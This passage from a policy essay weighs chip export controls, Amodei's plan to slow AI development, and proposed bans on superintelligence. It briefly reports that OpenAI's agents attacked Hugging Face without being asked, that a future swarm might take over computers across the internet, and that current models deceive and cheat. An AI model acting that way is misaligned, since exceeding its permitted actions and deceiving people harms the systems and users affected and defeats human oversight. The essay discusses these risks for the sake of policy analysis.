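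In the model, this strategy increases the lead, Δ. With an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises safety to 0.4, just as halving enmity would. A larger lead also doesn't depend on trust. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic estimated that tighter controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and said that such a lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly argues that a longer lead would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

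Developers might not use the buffer for safety. In the model, the leader wants to be careful and only the follower prevents it. But the United States has several leading developers, and without the legal framework that Amodei also wants, they might use a two-year lead over China to race each other. He also expects China to develop its own chips eventually, which would end the buffer.

Withholding chips could also increase enmity. Suppose new controls increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but alarm Beijing so much that its enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety remains 0.4, and the two governments trust each other less.

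Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay suggest that this drawback is real. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", although a company executive had written it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted that cooperation with China would eventually be necessary while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies. According to *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* (Chen), the Global Times warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

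Western critics have made similar points. The Decoder called the coalition of democracies in Amodei's June essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Toda Peace Institute objected that a closed group of states could not manage risks such as an engineered disease or an AI out of control, because these would not stop at the coalition's borders. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

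The critics are right that a government will find it hard to trust a rival openly trying to hold it back. But they have not shown that selling China more chips would create trust. Beijing might buy the chips and remain suspicious, which would shrink the American lead without reducing enmity. Restrictions have also not prevented every agreement. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and two years later Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement required little sacrifice, though, and a rule against something either government badly wanted to do would need more trust.

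### Slowing down while staying ahead

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, though he still opposed a halt. He pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not say how likely he thought this was.

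Amodei also explained that he had not supported the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

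His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that others could check the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He combined these steps with tighter chip controls and, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

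In November he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

The plan uses up the lead that the chip controls are meant to create. If the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and slows down enough to gain a year or two, it could lose most or all of that lead unless China slows down too. According to Chen, Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Leavy (2026) states the objection bluntly in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

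The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation or copy American methods. It becomes less persuasive as they approach the frontier, because they would then depend more on their own research.

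Karpf agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei should not set the pace, because his company is winning. A limit on new models could protect Anthropic's position just as chip controls protect America's. The answer is to have elected governments set the limits and independent evaluators enforce them, which is roughly what Amodei now asks for. A sceptical Chinese official might accept this answer about Anthropic and still ask why Americans should decide how fast China may go.

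### Prohibiting superintelligence

Other campaigners want governments to forbid the most dangerous systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

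In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, permanently ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the department would review every year. During the pause, developers could not train or modify such systems, or release any not already released.

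Under the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

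Both bills were still in committee in late November. They will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. The incoming Democratic majority may not help much, because the bills came from the party's progressive wing and the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licences for new models.

The argument for prohibition does not depend on trusting the winner. In the race model, enmity matters only because a rival might build AI safely and then enjoy the benefits. If nobody could control superintelligence, winning would be worth nothing, and even enemies would have no reason to race. They would only need to agree about the danger and be able to check that neither was taking the risk by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* argues that even when the dangers are less extreme, racing is not in a country's own interest, because governments overestimate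 the gains and racing makes their rivals more likely to race too.

Each government must be convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable. If Washington believes this but Beijing believes that its own engineers can manage it, only Washington will stop. A country that stops alone also gives the lead to whoever continues. The bill's sponsors try to address this through diplomacy and export controls, but an American law could take effect long before any agreement with China.

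It would also be hard to define which systems to ban. The proposed ban covers AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This would probably include what Amodei calls powerful AI, which he expects to cure most major diseases. No single test shows when a system meets either criterion. A limit on the computation used in training is easier to check, but it becomes less effective as methods improve.

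A prohibition could still gain some of the force of a taboo, because many people already find the idea of machines beyond human control repugnant. But the governments of the two leading AI powers, and many of their companies, still expect advanced AI to make them richer and safer, whereas armies thought they could do without blinding lasers.

### Whether the danger is overstated

Some scientists reject the fear behind these proposals. Amodei attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun the view that developers train models to do what people ask, so models have no reason to do something dangerous unprompted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, argued in 2025 that it is a "normal technology". They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they expect people to keep control through ordinary methods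 such as audits and restricted access. They would rather strengthen society's defences than prevent people from building more capable systems.

Amodei rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably turn against humanity. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that people who do not build AI underestimate how unpredictable it is. But he also sees that unpredictability as a reason for caution, because a strange and persistent failure could be dangerous even if the system is not seeking power.

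Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' view. It does not show that future systems will escape control permanently. A sceptic can reasonably answer that better security would have stopped the agents, and that companies have a strong interest in preventing another such attack. That answer is less reassuring because those companies are competing to release the next model.

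If the sceptics are right, governments have less reason to prohibit superintelligence, and also less reason to race for it, since a normal technology is unlikely to give one country lasting power over the others. They would still have reason to build taboos on misuse, because existing AI systems are capable enough for mass surveillance.
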